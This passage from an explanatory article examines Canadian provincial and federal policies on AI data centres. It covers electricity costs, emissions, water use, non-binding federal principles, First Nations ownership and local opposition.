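Alberta limited new large grid connections to 1,200 MW until 2028, and BLG reports that two projects took all of it, one with 970 MW and the other with 230 MW. Other developers will mostly have to generate their own power. In *Powering new pathways for data centres* (2025), the Government of Alberta proposed giving priority to those that do.

A data centre with its own gas plant is less likely to raise its neighbours' electricity bills, but it pollutes more than one running on hydroelectricity. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 100 MW of constant demand would produce 350,000 tonnes a year. In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, the advocacy group Environmental Defence estimates that Alberta's 30 proposed data centres, if all are built, would emit at least 24 million tonnes a year and could double the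 province's electricity demand.

Alberta also has a levy on data centres, but it may not raise much extra money. According to BLG's *Alberta doubles down on data centre mandate*, a company can deduct the full levy from its provincial corporate income tax once the data centre is profitable.

In a draft "playbook" released in August 2026, the Government of Ontario (2026) proposed that data centres should pay the full cost of their electricity and that the province would offer them only non-financial support. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario launches data centre playbook* adds that some data centres would have their own class of electricity rates. A separate class makes it easier to charge them for the new supply they need without changing what households pay. Data centres that didn't meet the province's requirements would not be allowed to connect to the grid, according to the Government of Ontario's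 *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres*.

New Brunswick's policy of November 19, 2026, is more demanding on rates. Kervin (2026), in *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*, reports that it covers projects already under review as well as new ones. Going by EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Sets Power and Community Standards for Data Centers* (2026), a developer has to satisfy the province on five matters:

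- The electricity system and its customers must benefit, and service must stay reliable.
- The project must have economic value, such as investment, jobs, training and research.
- It must be technically and financially sound.
- The developer must address the effects on emissions, air, water, land and local infrastructure.
- It must consult communities and First Nations throughout, and back its commitments to them with binding agreements.

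In the earlier example, only the case with spare power would clearly pass the first test. In the other two, the data centre would have to pay more or supply its own electricity.

The policy isn't fully backed by law yet. The government still has to amend the Electricity Act to establish its role in approving power deals, and the Local Governance Act to let communities judge projects and negotiate benefits. It also plans to make large data centres register for an environmental assessment. NB Power, the provincial utility, has 10 applications totalling up to 900 MW, while the energy minister puts the requests at about 950 MW.

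In *New Brunswick's new data centre policy allows communities to share opinions*, Morgan (2026) quotes Jean-Claude D'Amours, the minister in charge, as saying, "We will say no to projects that don't meet our requirements." Nick Tsergas, who founded a campaign against data centres, questioned whether local opposition could stop a project and objected that the policy sets no size limit. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University, argued in The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects* (2026) that clear rules make a province more attractive to developers, because investors no longer have to worry that the rules will change halfway through a project.

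### How much water would they use?

Water use varies much more than electricity use because it depends on the cooling method. At the EU average given earlier, a 300 MW site like Bell's would use about 840 million litres a year. Bell says its site will use almost no water for cooling.

The Regina data centre will pump liquid through sealed pipes and cool it with outside air, so no water will evaporate. Bell plans to fill the system once, with treated water delivered in drums, and to use private cisterns instead of the municipal supply for cooling. It told the municipality that it would need a water connection only for ordinary domestic use and fire protection. John Watson, a Bell group president, told reporters in August that there would be "zero consumption."

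The design makes that plausible, though metered water use from a hot summer would be better evidence. Cooling without evaporation also takes more electricity, which shifts some of the water use to SaskPower's coal plants.

Telus also promised closed-loop cooling, but that term describes only the sealed pipes indoors, and an operator can still evaporate water in a cooling tower on the roof. BetaKit reports that Telus was looking at ways to use Vancouver's rainfall to offset its water demand, so the company presumably expected to need some water.

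Even a site that evaporates water may not use an unusual amount. Residents of Nanaimo, British Columbia, worried about a proposed data centre's use of drinking water during droughts. City staff estimated that the completed centre would use 55,000 to 69,000 litres a day, which they considered comparable to other businesses in the city, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Full steam ahead*. But large facilities can use millions of gallons a day, according to a US institute cited by BetaKit. A community would learn more from a yearly limit in litres than from a promise to use a closed loop.

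### The federal principles

ISED announced Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles on September 3, 2026. There are five, and BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada's new data centre framework* explains what Solomon said they mean in practice:

- Lasting local benefits can include jobs, training, research partnerships and access to compute.
- To avoid shifting electricity costs to Canadians, operators must pay the costs they create, protect the grid's reliability and, where required, contribute to new supply.
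- To minimise water use and environmental harm, they must protect local fresh water. Efficient projects, such as those with closed-loop cooling or waste heat recovery, should get priority.
- They must give residents independently verifiable information about noise, emissions, power and water.
- Projects must have strategic value for Canada, through investment, work for Canadian suppliers and compute capacity.

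Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed 23 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Bell, Telus, Cohere and Buzz.

Bell's two tenants in Regina, Cerebras and CoreWeave, were not on that first list of signatories, and neither was Westbank. Bell can take responsibility for its building's water and electricity, but its tenants haven't promised Canadians any access to the computing capacity.

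The federal government can't penalise a signatory for breaking the principles, because they include no compliance mechanism. Solomon left enforcement to provinces and municipalities, and said provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth" (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*).

Dru Jay, who runs the advocacy group Council of Canadians, said of the federal guidelines in CTV News' *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback*, "As far as I can tell, there'll be no consequences at all." Solomon replied that it was still valuable for industry leaders to recognise early that communities have high standards. The transparency principle could be the most useful, because a town with reliable figures for water and power can write them into an enforceable permit or contract.

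The principle on electricity costs is open to interpretation. Google's *Supporting Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* commits the company to paying for all its power and for new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth". That clearly covers a power line built for Google alone, but if a utility builds a power plant because Google, a mine and 50,000 electric cars all need electricity, Google and the utility could disagree about how much of the cost Google caused.

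For projects selected under the January call, Ottawa could make the principles a binding condition of any guarantee or purchase, and withhold payment if a developer broke them. This would probably protect the public better than adding more signatories, but it would only cover projects whose developers want federal help.

### First Nations as partners or owners

ISED said in January that it would prefer projects with Indigenous participation, which can mean anything from job training to majority ownership. Bell's agreement with George Gordon First Nation, which Beveridge describes, is near the low end of that range. It is a memorandum on workforce development, with no publicly disclosed ownership stake or measurable target for buying from the First Nation's businesses.

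Chief Shawn Longman welcomed the prospect of jobs at the site, but Don Ross, who runs the First Nation's development company, said the community should "have a chance to compete for all $12bn of that opportunity." Not everyone in the community supports the project, and one member asked for the federal review mentioned earlier.

Ownership would probably be worth much more to the First Nation than jobs. A 10 per cent stake in Bell's $1.7 billion site would cost about $170 million and, if Bell's forecast is right, earn about $25 million a year. All 80 permanent jobs would pay $12 million a year, even at a generous $150,000 each. The First Nation would have to borrow most of the money for a stake and could lose it if the tenants failed, but federal loan guarantees exist for this purpose.

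Other energy projects show that such deals are possible. The Haisla Nation owns 50.1 per cent of Cedar LNG, a gas export project in British Columbia. The province also requires First Nations to own at least 25 per cent of new wind projects that sell power to BC Hydro, and they will own 51 per cent of the latest four. BC Hydro considers benefits to First Nations when it chooses data centres, but neither the province nor ISED has set a minimum First Nations ownership share for data centres.

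### Local opposition and the call for a pause

More than two-thirds of Canadians oppose having data centres built near their homes, according to an Angus Reid Institute poll that BetaKit cites. A developer can therefore expect opposition almost anywhere people live. Those opposed may still support building data centres elsewhere in Canada, since people often object to living near things they want built.

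Several municipalities have already paused new data centres, including Mississauga, Oakville and Sault Ste. Marie in Ontario and Rocky View County in Alberta. In New Brunswick, about 150 people protested at the legislature in June against a 390 MW project near Lorneville, outside Saint John, that would have its own gas plant. Wark (2026) reports in *Holt government refuses data centre moratorium as activists rally against Lorneville project* that the Liberal government rejected a Green resolution for an immediate moratorium that the protesters had come to support. The project's developers will now have to pass the province's new test.

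Residents also worry about noise, heat and how few permanent jobs the sites create. In Alberta, a First Nation has asked for a federal review of the huge Wonder Valley project. The Environmental Law Centre argues in *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* that without assessments, the public lacks basic information about what Alberta's data centres would do.

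Developers have responded to some of these objections. Westbank told BetaKit that its Vancouver projects would displace no housing or farmland, that it was using advanced soundproofing, and that both projects had gone through "extensive public consultation". Other developers point to waste heat recovery and to generating their own power. Generating power on site protects neighbours' electricity bills, but burning gas to do so strengthens the objections about noise and air pollution.

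In May, Avi Lewis of the federal New Democrats called for an immediate pause on building new AI data centres "until federal guardrails are in place". In September, Don Davies, the party's leader in Parliament, argued that legislators should understand the benefits and risks before letting companies rush ahead with projects that use public resources.

The case for a pause is strongest where a utility would have to build new plants, because a bad contract could affect bills for decades. It's weaker where there is spare power, since other customers would lose the data centre's contribution during the pause. Ottawa could pause its own support immediately, but stopping construction across the country would be much harder without the provinces' cooperation.

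Solomon's main argument against waiting is that Canada will need the compute anyway. BetaKit reports that at the September launch of the principles, the minister warned that Canadians would end up buying from other countries whatever they didn't build at home. That is a good reason to build some data centres, but it doesn't justify a low price for power or a secret contract, since a province can refuse both and still let a data centre go ahead.
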